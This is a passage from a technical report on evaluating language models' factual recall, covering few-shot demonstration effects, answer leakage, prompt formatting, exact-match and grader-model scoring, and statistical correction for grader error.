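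A demonstration about Scottish cottages can't supply the fact that Troy is in Turkey. If the model can't produce that fact from its weights, a demonstration can at most encourage a short guess, unless the demonstration happens to contain the answer.

### Similar questions and leaked answers

Demonstrations are more likely to contain the answer when the tester chooses them for their similarity to the question. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, measured similarity with an encoder, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers that a program can compare. For each test question, they put the most similar training questions and their answers in GPT-3's prompt, using 64 demonstrations for Natural Questions and WebQuestions and 10 for TriviaQA.

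| EM score | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, random demonstrations | 28.6 | 41.0 | 59.2 |
| GPT-3, similar questions as demonstrations | 41.6 | 50.2 | 62.4 |
| No GPT-3: copy the answer to the most similar question | 24.0 | 23.9 | 26.2 |

Using similar questions as demonstrations added 13 points on Natural Questions, almost as much as OpenAI had gained by going from no demonstrations to 64 random ones. The gain was again smallest on TriviaQA, where the score fell to 57.5 with one of the three encoders that Liu and colleagues tried.

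The last row of the table suggests that leaked answers played a large part. For about a quarter of the test questions, the most similar training question had an answer that matched the test question's gold answer. (A later section discusses this overlap.) If GPT-3 would have answered 28.6% of those questions in Natural Questions correctly anyway and copied the answers to the rest, its score would have risen by 24.0 × (1 − 0.286), or about 17 points, which is more than it actually gained. The same calculation gives 14 points for WebQuestions and 11 for TriviaQA, compared with actual gains of 9 and 3.

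This is only an upper estimate, since GPT-3 could answer the overlapping questions without copying and may have known their answers more often than those to the other questions. Liu and colleagues conclude from the low scores for copying that the search and GPT-3 work together. That may be right, but copying could still have produced most of the improvement, even though it scores low on its own.

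Their examples from Natural Questions include both leaks and legitimate help. One question asks which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence, are modelled on. With random demonstrations, GPT-3 answered "Shalimar gardens". When the search found a training question that asks nearly the same thing, with the answer "The Persian style of architecture", GPT-3 answered "The Persian gardens". The gold answer is "Persian garden", so the leak made the answer correct, although it would fail exact match unless the answer key also lists the plural.

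Another question is where the Dewey decimal system came from. With random demonstrations, GPT-3 named the Library of Congress. It correctly answered "Melvil Dewey" when the demonstrations were similar questions, about where the name Jack Russell came from (Reverend John Russell) and where the formula for the area of a circle came from (Archimedes). These demonstrations don't mention Dewey, but they show that the answer should be a person.

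One way to separate the two effects would be to exclude every training question that shares a gold answer with the test question and then repeat the search. Liu and colleagues instead varied the number of training questions available to search, from 1,000 to 70,000. With more questions, scores rose when the demonstrations were similar to the test question and changed little when they were random. This result fits both explanations, because a larger collection contains more leaks and also more questions of the same type. A score obtained with a search for each question isn't strictly a closed-book score, since some of the facts may come from the prompt.

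Settings other than the demonstrations also affect the score. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 59.2 on TriviaQA with ten random demonstrations, five points less than OpenAI reported with none. They used a different decoding method from OpenAI's, and their prompt may have differed too.

### Demonstrations that the model can answer itself

A tester might also choose demonstrations by whether the model already knows their answers. Too many obscure questions could encourage the model to make things up, while too many easy ones might not encourage it to guess. In *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) compared sets of five demonstrations, using questions that each had several correct answers. They counted a demonstration as known if the model had answered it correctly on its own, half-known if it had got about half of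 the answers right, and unknown if it had got none right. The score combines the share of the model's answers that matched a gold answer with the share of the gold answers it found.

| Question set and model | Unknown | Half-known | Known | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 2 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 20.3 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| QAMPARI, Llama 2 | 10.9 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 10.3 |
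| QAMPARI, GPT-3.5 | 14.8 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| QUEST, Llama 2 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| QUEST, GPT-3.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

Half-known demonstrations did best in all six rows, but never by more than half a point. Known demonstrations did better than unknown ones in four rows and worse in two. According to the paper's abstract, unknown demonstrations reduce performance, but there is no clear winner between known and unknown in the main text, which fits the table better.

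In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the demonstration questions fixed and varied which of several correct answers they showed for each. If the question was who had been president of the United States, they could show a famous president or an obscure one. Scores tended to rise when the answer shown was more predictable to the model. Demonstrations may therefore affect how readily a model draws on its knowledge as well as how it writes its answers. The differences are small compared with the 21 points InstructGPT gained from having demonstrations at all, though results for questions with several answers may differ from those for the usual questions with a single answer.

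### Order, separators and wording

Changing the order of the demonstrations made little difference to GPT-3's scores on factual questions. Liu and colleagues gave it 64 demonstrations similar to each test question, tried five orders on Natural Questions, and got scores between 41.6 and 42.8. The highest score came from placing the most similar demonstration last, right before the test question, but the opposite order did slightly better on WebQuestions and TriviaQA.

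On other tasks, the order of the demonstrations can matter almost as much as which ones are chosen. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each, on text classification, mathematics and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The standard deviation of scores was 2.0 points when only the order changed and 2.3 points when only the demonstrations changed. For GPT-5 nano, a small model, order mattered slightly more than selection. An order that worked well on one set of mathematics problems did no better than average on another.

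The order of demonstrations may matter less when there are many of them. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found this for classification, but the opposite for reasoning tasks. Recalling a single fact is probably closer to classification in this respect, and the small differences in Liu's 64-shot test are consistent with that. However, neither study tested the effect of order on factual questions for a 2026 model.

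The character that separates demonstrations can have a much larger effect, at least on multiple-choice tests. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators, such as line breaks, commas and hash signs. On MMLU, the best and worst separators differed by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6 with "@" and 33.0 with "?".

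Such gaps between extremes exaggerate the typical effect. GPT-4o's average over all separators was 69.3, so most of them must have worked fairly well. The line break, the usual separator in closed-book prompts, was one of the best choices overall. Su and colleagues didn't test short factual answers, where an unusual separator could cause another problem. If the demonstrations don't end in line breaks, the model may not end its answer with one either, and an extraction rule that cuts the output at the first line break would then keep too much text.

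In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) included factual questions when they tested how much the wording of the prompt matters. They wrote 12 versions of the prompt with GPT-4o's help and tested seven post-trained models. For 50 SimpleQA questions, people also marked GPT-4.1 mini's answers to all 12 versions. On 44 questions (88%), all 12 answers received the same verdict. Some of this agreement probably comes from questions so obscure that the model always got them wrong, but the wording could have changed the verdict on only six questions.

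In other tests, much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from the scoring method. On a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts when a program scored the answer options by their probabilities. When a grader model judged the written answers instead, accuracy had a standard deviation of only half a point. Hua and colleagues had no exact-match scores for SimpleQA, so they couldn't measure this effect on factual questions. InstructGPT's results suggest it would be large, because exact-match scores there also changed far more with the prompt than human judgments did.

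A prompt's wording can determine whether a model produces a fact at all. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained small models on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. One model, which was trained on facts only as statements, gave the right capital 99.5% of the time when prompted with "The capital of X is", 2.4% of the time with "The capital of X:", and never with "- Capital of X:".

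A second model was first trained on other facts in five formats, including questions and dialogues. It then learned the new capitals from the same statements as the first model, but reached 98% on the list format, which it had never seen in training. Initial training on false capitals also helped, raising average accuracy on the two difficult formats from 1% to 68%, compared with 98% after training on true ones. A model can therefore learn how to respond to a type of request from examples whose content is wrong.

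The last few words before the answer mattered most. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text at the start of the prompt changed nothing, but accuracy rose from near zero to 81% when the list request ended in "is" instead of a colon. LLaMA's prompt ends in "A:", which could in principle cause the same kind of failure for a fact that appeared only in ordinary prose in its training data. Large models' training data includes many question-and-answer pages, though, and Jang and colleagues found that even a small share of such formats helped a good deal. They changed the models' training and did not test whether demonstrations in the prompt would have the same effect.

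### Do post-trained models still need demonstrations?

Post-trained models can follow an instruction to answer briefly, so they should need demonstrations less than base models. Several recent studies of other tasks suggest the same. *FewMMBench* (2026), which tests models on images and text, found that demonstrations barely helped instruction-tuned models and sometimes hurt them, whereas some base models gained more than ten points. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), which measures whether models answer in the requested form, three demonstrations helped 12 of 20 post-trained models, but the improvements were small and inconsistent.

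Current models can still gain a lot when the demonstrations contain information they need. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) used a puzzle about a network of fruit names, which a model can solve only with information from the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right with 32 demonstrations, far more than with none. Trivia questions are different because the answer has to come from the model's weights.

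Testers often use demonstrations with post-trained models anyway, to keep the answers short. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) uses two for this purpose in a closed-book test of GPT, Llama and Qwen models. Thakur and colleagues combined five demonstrations with an instruction to be brief. None of these studies compares demonstrations with an instruction alone on the same factual questions. An instruction such as "answer with a name or a date only" could probably produce most of the gain in exact match that InstructGPT got from 64 demonstrations, but it wouldn't convey a benchmark's less obvious conventions, such as when answers should include a full date.

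In Khalil and Mourad's contest entry, the choice between a base and a post-trained model made a larger difference than the style of the prompt. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a few completed sentences, such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres", followed by an unfinished one about another place. In a trial on 100 places, the base model got 88% right and the post-trained version 58%. The post-trained version got 59% when asked in its normal chat format, so the completion format did not cause its lower score. Differences in wording are unlikely to explain the gap either, because a program read the number from each answer and accepted anything within 5% of the gold answer.

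Across all six types of fact in the contest, the base model scored 0.684 and the post-trained model 0.568, even though the post-trained model had a detailed prompt with demonstrations and an extra round of yes-or-no checks. Khalil and Mourad attribute this to facts lost in post-training. The loss varies by model. In the trial on areas, it was 29 points for Gemma 3 27B but only 8 for both the older Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo. Both versions answered each question several times and the most frequent answer counted, so the gap might differ on a test that takes one answer per question. Still, when a base model with demonstrations outscores its post-trained version on a closed-book test, the reason may be better recall as well as better formatting.

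## Do other graders judge answers better?

Most alternatives to exact match accept more of the correct answers, but they require more resources, and some also accept more wrong answers. The simplest is a longer answer key, which keeps the string comparison. The most flexible is a grader model, which judges the response using the question and the gold answer.

### Longer answer keys

Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, looked up gold answers in Freebase, the database behind WebQuestions, and added every alias they found. To "Sun Life Stadium", for example, they added "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Pro Player Park" and other names. For TriviaQA, they started with one gold answer per question and then added the Wikipedia aliases that come with the dataset. They scored the same system, which copies its answers from Wikipedia, with and without the added aliases.

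| | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answers with known aliases | 72% | 32% | 88% |
| Answers per question, original key | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Answers per question, longer key | 13.0 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| EM, original key | 34.9 | 18.9 | 49.9 |
| EM, longer key | 36.4 | 19.6 | 54.7 |

The last column shows that without TriviaQA's aliases, exact match would have rejected about 9% of the answers it accepted with them.

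On Natural Questions, the longer answer key added only 1.5 points, while human marking usually adds ten or more. Databases list names but rarely have entries for dates, numbers or ordinary phrases. Different names for the same person or thing caused only 9% of the wrong rejections that Kamalloo and colleagues examined.

The added aliases caused few false acceptances. Si and colleagues checked 150 answers whose grade had changed from wrong to right and judged 145 of them correct. One debatable case was "Rufus" as the singer of "Tell Me Something Good", for which the original answer key has "Rufus and Chaka Khan". Aliases are riskier when the question asks for one particular name. For a question asking for Everton football club's nickname, the gold answer is "the people's club", but the database lists "Everton F.C." as an alias of that answer.

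A key can also hold regular expressions instead of fixed strings. For example, `(B\.? ?R\.?|Bhimrao( Ramji)?) Ambedkar` matches "B. R. Ambedkar", "BR Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". Someone has to write a pattern for every question and anticipate the variations.

On the 444 contest questions from 2002 that have such keys, the patterns still scored systems too low. Under the patterns, every modern system that Kamalloo and colleagues tested scored below the contest's original winner, a hand-engineered system that had scored 88.1%. But when people marked the answers, InstructGPT with demonstrations scored about three points above the old winner. That comparison may be unfair to the old system, because people seem to have marked only the newer systems' answers.

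### Small trained classifiers

A classifier can learn from human verdicts which differences in wording matter. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) begins by defining when one answer can replace another. The new answer must contain all the important information in the gold answer without adding anything misleading or much that is unnecessary. A more informative answer can therefore pass against a vaguer gold answer, but not the other way round. Equivalence also depends on the question, so "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question asks which teachers are retiring, but not if it asks about schools.

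Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human ratings of answers that had failed exact match on SQuAD. They used 9,090 of them to train BERT, an early Google language model, to predict the human verdict from the question, the gold answer and the new answer. The trained classifier, BEM, agreed with people on 89.7% of the test pairs. Token F1, with a pass mark tuned on the training data, agreed with them on 82.9%. Two people agreed with each other 92% of the time. On 300 answers to NQ-Open, which BEM had not been trained on, BEM agreed with the researchers on 87%.

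BEM learned only from answers that systems had copied from a passage, so extra detail in its training data was usually true. According to Bulian and colleagues, it generally accepts an answer with an added middle name or a more precise date, even if the detail is invented. This is a serious weakness in closed-book testing, where a model has no passage to copy from and may well make up such details.

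In *PEDANTS*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) built a much smaller classifier from the rules of human quiz competitions, including *Jeopardy!*. PEDANTS first predicts the type of question, such as "who" or "when", and which of seven rules applies. One rule accepts well-known aliases, and another requires exact dates. A simple statistical model then combines these predictions with the words themselves and how much they overlap.

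PEDANTS can treat two answers differently even when they have the same amount of overlap with the reference answer. "Joseph Biden" has a token F1 of 0.5 against "Joe Biden", and so does "2021" against "Jan 20, 2021". Under the PEDANTS rules, "Joseph Biden" is correct, but "2021" is incorrect if the question asks when Biden became president.

The table shows what 10,000 verdicts cost in the tests by Li and colleagues. Prometheus 2 is an open grader model trained to assess long texts.

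| Grader | Time | Disk space | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 3 seconds | none | none |
| PEDANTS | 1 minute | 5 MB | none |
| RoBERTa classifier, similar to BEM | 5 minutes | 499 MB | none |
| GPT-4 | 2 hours 20 minutes | unknown | $120 |
| Prometheus 2 | almost 19 hours | 12 GB | none |

GPT-4 matched human verdicts best overall, with PEDANTS second at ranking models. More expensive graders weren't always better. Prometheus 2 sometimes rejected "No." when the gold answer was "No". PEDANTS can't match "chilly" with "cold" if the words are missing from its training data. The RoBERTa classifier confused related words with opposite or different meanings, such as "left" and "right" or "apple" and "pear". GPT-4 accepted "2018" for "March 25, 2018", an error under the quiz rules, although other researchers' human markers would have accepted it.

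Experts also disagree on some cases. A *Jeopardy!* clue asked which capital the anarchist Kropotkin had written an encyclopaedia entry on. The gold answer was Moscow, but the judges also accepted Saint Petersburg, which was Russia's capital for most of his life.

Another approach compares meanings without training a classifier on verdicts. *A-VERT* (Aguirre, Caso and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. It then checks whether a response is closer to a group of correct answers or to a group of wrong ones, and its verdicts matched people's 96% of the time. The method needs a set of wrong answers, which multiple-choice tests supply but NQ-Open and TriviaQA don't.

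### SimpleQA's grading prompt

A grader model needs no training on human verdicts, because the prompt contains the rules. For SimpleQA, OpenAI prompts the grader to choose one of three verdicts. The prompt contains a definition and examples of each verdict, followed by the question, the gold answer and the response to be graded. The examples below are responses to a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The gold answer is Wout Weghorst.

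| Verdict | Condition | Example response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the full gold answer and doesn't contradict it | "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the gold answer, even tentatively | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | Doesn't give the full gold answer, but doesn't contradict it either | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

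Exact match would mark the response in the first row wrong, and containment match would mark the response in the second row correct. Neither has a separate grade for the third.

The prompt also gives rules for some commonly disputed cases. If the gold answer contains more than the question requires, the response needs only the required part. For example, either "Season 7, Episode 20" or "White Wedding" is enough to identify the *Grey's Anatomy* episode in which Meredith and Derek legally marry. A response may also omit what is obvious from the question. If the question is which city OpenAI is headquartered in, "San Francisco" counts as correct even though the gold answer is "San Francisco, California".

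To find weak points in this prompt for SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues had a grader mark each response ten times, with a setting that makes its output highly random. They then read the responses on which the ten verdicts disagreed most. Some gave the right answer but added information or corrected the question. Others were nearly right about a number. For example, according to the answer key, the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour, while one response gave three a minute, or 180 an hour. The grader also had trouble with responses that claimed the information didn't exist or politely avoided the question.

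Haas and colleagues made four changes:

- The key now states an acceptable range for some numbers, in place of a general rule about significant figures.
- The grader should judge only the part of the response that answers the question, and ignore extra information unless it contradicts the gold answer.
- A response that lists several candidates has to settle on one of them. If it doesn't, it counts as not attempted, so listing guesses gains nothing.
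- The prompt has more examples of ways to decline.

The new prompt has 1,124 words, up from 963. The choice of grader matters even with a detailed prompt. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the answers for all their published scores.

### The first grader models

The early evidence was mixed. In 2023 Kamalloo and colleagues graded 12 systems both by hand and with InstructGPT. InstructGPT's ranking of the systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.75 with the human ranking, compared with 0.70 for BEM and 0.23 for exact match. A tau of 0.75 means that InstructGPT and the human graders ordered about 87% of the pairs of systems the same way.

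The graders did worst on InstructGPT's own answers:

| Accuracy of InstructGPT according to | No demonstrations | 64 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.4 | 75.8 |
| InstructGPT grader | 77.1 | 67.8 |
| BEM | 63.5 | 59.5 |

Both graders rated the version without demonstrations higher, while people rated the version with demonstrations higher. The InstructGPT grader can't simply have favoured its own answers, because it overrated one version and underrated the other. The length of the answers is a more likely cause. Of the 86 wrong answers that InstructGPT gave without demonstrations, 47 were the long ones with untraceable claims. The InstructGPT grader accepted 30 of these 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9, so they accepted at least 35%, 21% and 10% of all 86 wrong answers, respectively.

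A grader could also be less accurate than simple string matching. Wang and colleagues compared a GPT-3.5 grader's verdicts with human ones on Natural Questions. For short answers from DPR+FiD, the grader agreed with people 93.6% of the time, and exact match agreed 89.7% of the time. For Bing Chat's long answers, the grader's agreement fell to 69.5%, while containment match reached 82.3%. Containment match also did slightly better than the grader on answers from ChatGPT-4 and from GPT-3.5 itself. When two people judged the same answers, they agreed on at least 95% of them for every system.

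### Graders in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two graders agree on 94% of answers. If each marks half of the answers correct, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.88. If each marks 90% correct, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.67. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) recommends kappa as the main figure because raw agreement can make a grader look much better than it is. *CLEV* (2025) warns that kappa can be low despite high agreement on TriviaQA, where most answers are correct. Reporting both kappa and raw agreement is therefore best.

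On short factual answers, good graders now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), one Llama 3.1 grader reached a kappa of 0.93 on TriviaQA answers. For *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people checked 400 short answers, half of which Gemini 2.5 Flash had marked correct. Gemini's kappa was 0.97 with one person and 0.93 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.95. Because the sample was evenly split, these values mean that Gemini disagreed with the first person on about 6 answers and with the second on about 14. It also didn't noticeably favour its own answers over GPT-4o's.

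The choice between two strong graders also makes little difference. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. In most disagreements, Gemini marked the response as partly correct or put it in a catch-all category, while GPT-5 gave a definite verdict. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that even a small model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, graded answers to difficult exam questions at close to human level. This is plausible because comparing an answer with a reference answer is easier than finding the answer.

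Results are worse for some other tasks and graders. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) used a human check and found its grader 92% accurate on short answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the grader agreed with people 88.3% of the time on legal questions about statutes. Nearly all its errors came from being too strict, and it often rejected true answers that weren't specific enough. *BLUEX v2* (2026) found mostly lenient errors on Brazilian university entrance exams. Its grader agreed with two reviewers 89.5% and 87.0% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 94.5% of the time. Because errors can go in either direction, a grader's record on one test doesn't reliably predict its bias on another.

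Deciding whether a model declined to answer may be harder than comparing names. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's labels for abstention matched a person's 84% of the time. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini labeled the response an abstention and the person did not.

Researchers sometimes combine several graders by taking the majority verdict or averaging their scores. *Reference-Guided Verdict* found that majority votes improved agreement with people in most cases. But voting can't remove an error that all the graders share. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that graders working only from a reference answer tend to reject correct answers that the reference omits, and averaging their scores doesn't help. Without a reference, though, graders tend to accept too many wrong answers.

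### When the grader disagrees with the answer key

Exact match follows the answer key even when the key is wrong. A grader model may instead rely on what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing the key's answers with false ones. In one example, the answer to a question about the best goalkeeper changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. Each grader then marked two full-sentence responses, one agreeing with the new key and one with the old. A grader that follows the key should accept the first response and reject the second.

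The table gives the share of correct verdicts when the false answer was a random answer of the same type as the correct one, such as another person. PopQA asks mostly about people and things, and SciQ about science.

| Grader | PopQA, true key | PopQA, false key | SciQ, true key | SciQ, false key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.2 | 85.7 | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.0 | 70.9 | 98.5 | 49.8 |
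| Qwen-3-30B | 99.5 | 86.5 | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.7 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

The graders' main error was rejecting responses that matched the false key. On SciQ, Llama must also have accepted at least 28% of the responses that contradicted the key, because it scored 36.2% and rejecting all of them would have given it at least 50%.

Accuracy usually fell much less when the false answer was plausible, such as another goalkeeper. It hardly fell when the new key matched what the grader would have answered, so the graders could follow the instructions. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem. Larger models weren't consistently better, but the two best graders in the table both reason before they answer.

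It isn't clear whether newer models have overcome this. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o rejected a false answer that matched the key, and suggests that stronger models may be worse. It bases this suggestion on GPT-5.2's performance on a general test of conflicts between a text and the model's memory, which is only indirect evidence about grading. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5's grading directly and found drops of less than three points.

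A grader that ignores the key may judge an answer more accurately if the key is wrong and the grader has learned the right answer. But ignoring the key also makes the score depend partly on the grader's knowledge. If the facts have changed since the grader's training, for instance, it may reject a correct answer that matches an updated key. Its knowledge is also least reliable on obscure questions, which make up most of SimpleQA.

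### The case for string matching

String matching is free, takes seconds, and always gives the same result for the same text. A company may update or withdraw a grader that is available only through its service, so scores from different years may differ for reasons unrelated to the tested models. Time and money matter most during training, when researchers test many versions of a model. Li and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 would take 21 hours and cost about a thousand dollars to mark 10,000 answers after each of three training rounds, for three models. They surveyed 14 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 12 used exact match or token F1.

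Exact match works reasonably well for comparing versions of the same base model. With the same demonstrations and extraction rule, all versions should answer in a similar short form, so exact match should reject a similar share of their correct answers. For longer answers, containment match can be enough if only the ranking matters. It was enough for the nine models that Thakur and colleagues tested on TriviaQA, and on both of Wang and colleagues' question sets, it correctly ranked the four systems that wrote long answers. These models differed a lot in ability, though, and models closer in ability would be harder to rank.

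String matching is hardest to defend when models write in different styles, as exact match's low ranking of InstructGPT shows. It also can't check whether a number falls within an accepted range or tell a wrong answer from a polite refusal. A grader model handles all of this much better, at least on short answers.

A tester can also combine the two methods by accepting all exact matches and sending only the remaining answers to a grader. Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer unless the key is wrong. This saves money, but any wrong answers that exact match accepts still count as correct.

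### Correcting a score for grader errors

If we know a grader's error rates, we can correct its score with the formula from the error model, *a* = (*E* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), where *E* is the observed score, *a* the true accuracy, *s* the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Medical statisticians have used this formula for imperfect diagnostic tests since 1978.

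The study of legal questions provides the necessary figures. Of every 100 answers, the grader and people both accepted 61.2 and both rejected 27.1. The grader alone rejected 10.8 and alone accepted 0.9. People therefore accepted 72.0 in total, which gives

$$s = \frac{61.2}{72.0} = 0.85, \qquad f = \frac{0.9}{28.0} \approx 0.03$$

If this grader gave another model a score of 45%, and its error rates were the same for that model, the corrected accuracy would be

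$$a = \frac{0.45 - 0.03}{0.85 - 0.03} \approx 0.51$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that whether a grader overrates or underrates a model depends on the model's true accuracy. The observed score is too high when that accuracy is below *f*/(*f* + 1 − *s*) and too low when it is above. For the grader of legal answers this threshold is about 18%, so it would underrate almost any useful model. A grader that accepts 90% of correct answers (*s*) and 30% of wrong ones (*f*) has a threshold of 75%, so it overrates weak models and underrates very strong ones.

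The corrected score is less certain than it looks, because *s* and *f* are themselves estimates from a limited number of human-marked answers. If the test has *n* questions, and people have marked *m*<sub>1</sub> correct answers and *m*<sub>0</sub> wrong ones to estimate the error rates, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \frac{\dfrac{E(1-E)}{n} + a^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1} + (1-a)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0}}{(s-f)^2}$$

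Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and people have marked 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. The grader in the example above then gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way. If people marked 200 random answers from the test without using the grader, the margin would be about 7 points, so this grader adds very little. A grader that accepts 98% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones would reduce the margin to about 4 points.

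In the legal example, most of the uncertainty from the human-marked sample comes from *s*, so marking extra correct answers would reduce it more than marking extra wrong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest marking about ten of each first, then using those estimates to decide how to divide the rest.

The correction still works when the new model's accuracy differs from that of the model used to estimate the error rates, as long as *s* and *f* stay the same, but they often change. The InstructGPT grader gave a higher score to the less accurate of two versions of the same model. Apart from chance, this could not have happened if its error rates had been equal for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises researchers not to share one set of error rates between models without a good reason, and to report the rates with their margins of error. When two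 models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make the less accurate one appear better.

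## What decides which questions a model gets right?

If an exact-match score reflects the facts in a model's weights, larger models should score higher because they have room for more facts, and every model should do better on facts that appear often in its training text. But a score can also rise because the test questions themselves were in the training text.

### DeepSeek's base models

Scores from the Chinese company DeepSeek show the effect of model size unusually clearly. DeepSeek trained two base models, V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) and V4-Pro (1.6 trillion), on almost the same amount of text (32 and 33 trillion tokens). The scores below come from DeepSeek's V4 report (2026), except those for V4.1-Flash, which come from a later DeepSeek report (2026). Each model got five demonstrations on TriviaQA and 25 on the other two sets. FACTS Parametric is another test of recall without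 documents.

| Base model | Parameters | TriviaQA | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 671 billion | 83.3 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 82.8 | 30.1 | 33.9 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a lookup memory | – | 42.3 | – |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 85.6 | 55.2 | 62.6 |

V4-Pro, which is more than five times as large as V4-Flash, scores 25 points higher on SimpleQA Verified but less than 3 points higher on TriviaQA. From TriviaQA alone, a reader would conclude that the larger model stores hardly any additional facts.

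The likelier explanation is that TriviaQA is saturated, as OpenAI put it in 2024, meaning that strong models already score close to the maximum they can reach. Even a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100, because exact match rejects some correct answers. In the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, it accepted about 90% of one system's correct answers on TriviaQA. At that rate, V4-Flash's true accuracy would be 92% and V4-Pro's 95%. The real rate for these models is unknown, but V4-Pro's can't be much below 86%, because the model scored 85.6 and its true accuracy can't exceed 100%.

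SimpleQA Verified is much harder, so it leaves plenty of room for a larger model to show what else it knows.

Size doesn't explain everything, though. V3.2 has more than twice as many parameters as V4-Flash but scores slightly lower on SimpleQA Verified and almost 7 points lower on FACTS Parametric. DeepSeek credits V4-Flash's "more parameter-efficient design", and better training text may also have helped.

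V4.1-Flash falls between the other two V4 models in both size and score. On a straight line between V4-Flash and V4-Pro, with size on a logarithmic scale, a model with 552 billion parameters would score 39.7, or 44.2 if the lookup memory is also counted. V4.1-Flash scored 42.3. Its closeness to the line could be a coincidence, since it has a different design and learned from 45 trillion tokens, some of them from images.

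V4.1-Flash does about as well as V4-Pro on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam (74.1 against 73.5), but is 13 points behind it on SimpleQA Verified. DeepSeek's description of the two models' world knowledge as comparable is therefore fair only for MMLU-Pro. A model can work out some exam answers by reasoning, but it has to remember facts such as who won an award in 2010.

Post-trained models from other companies have scored higher on SimpleQA Verified. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models released since then have probably passed that. (The benchmark's usual scorer is a grader model, so these figures aren't directly comparable with DeepSeek's exact-match scores.)

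Harder tests of recall leave even more room for improvement. *ListQA* (2026) tests models on whole lists of facts, and in October 2026 the best of 34 models scored below 37% under standard inference. Giving the models the right documents raised their scores by 34 to 65 points, so the models mainly lacked the facts.

### Why a score can jump

Some of V4-Pro's 25-point lead may come from the scoring rule. Exact match gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, so every token has to be correct. If an answer has *L* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

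$$\mathrm{EM} = p^{L}$$

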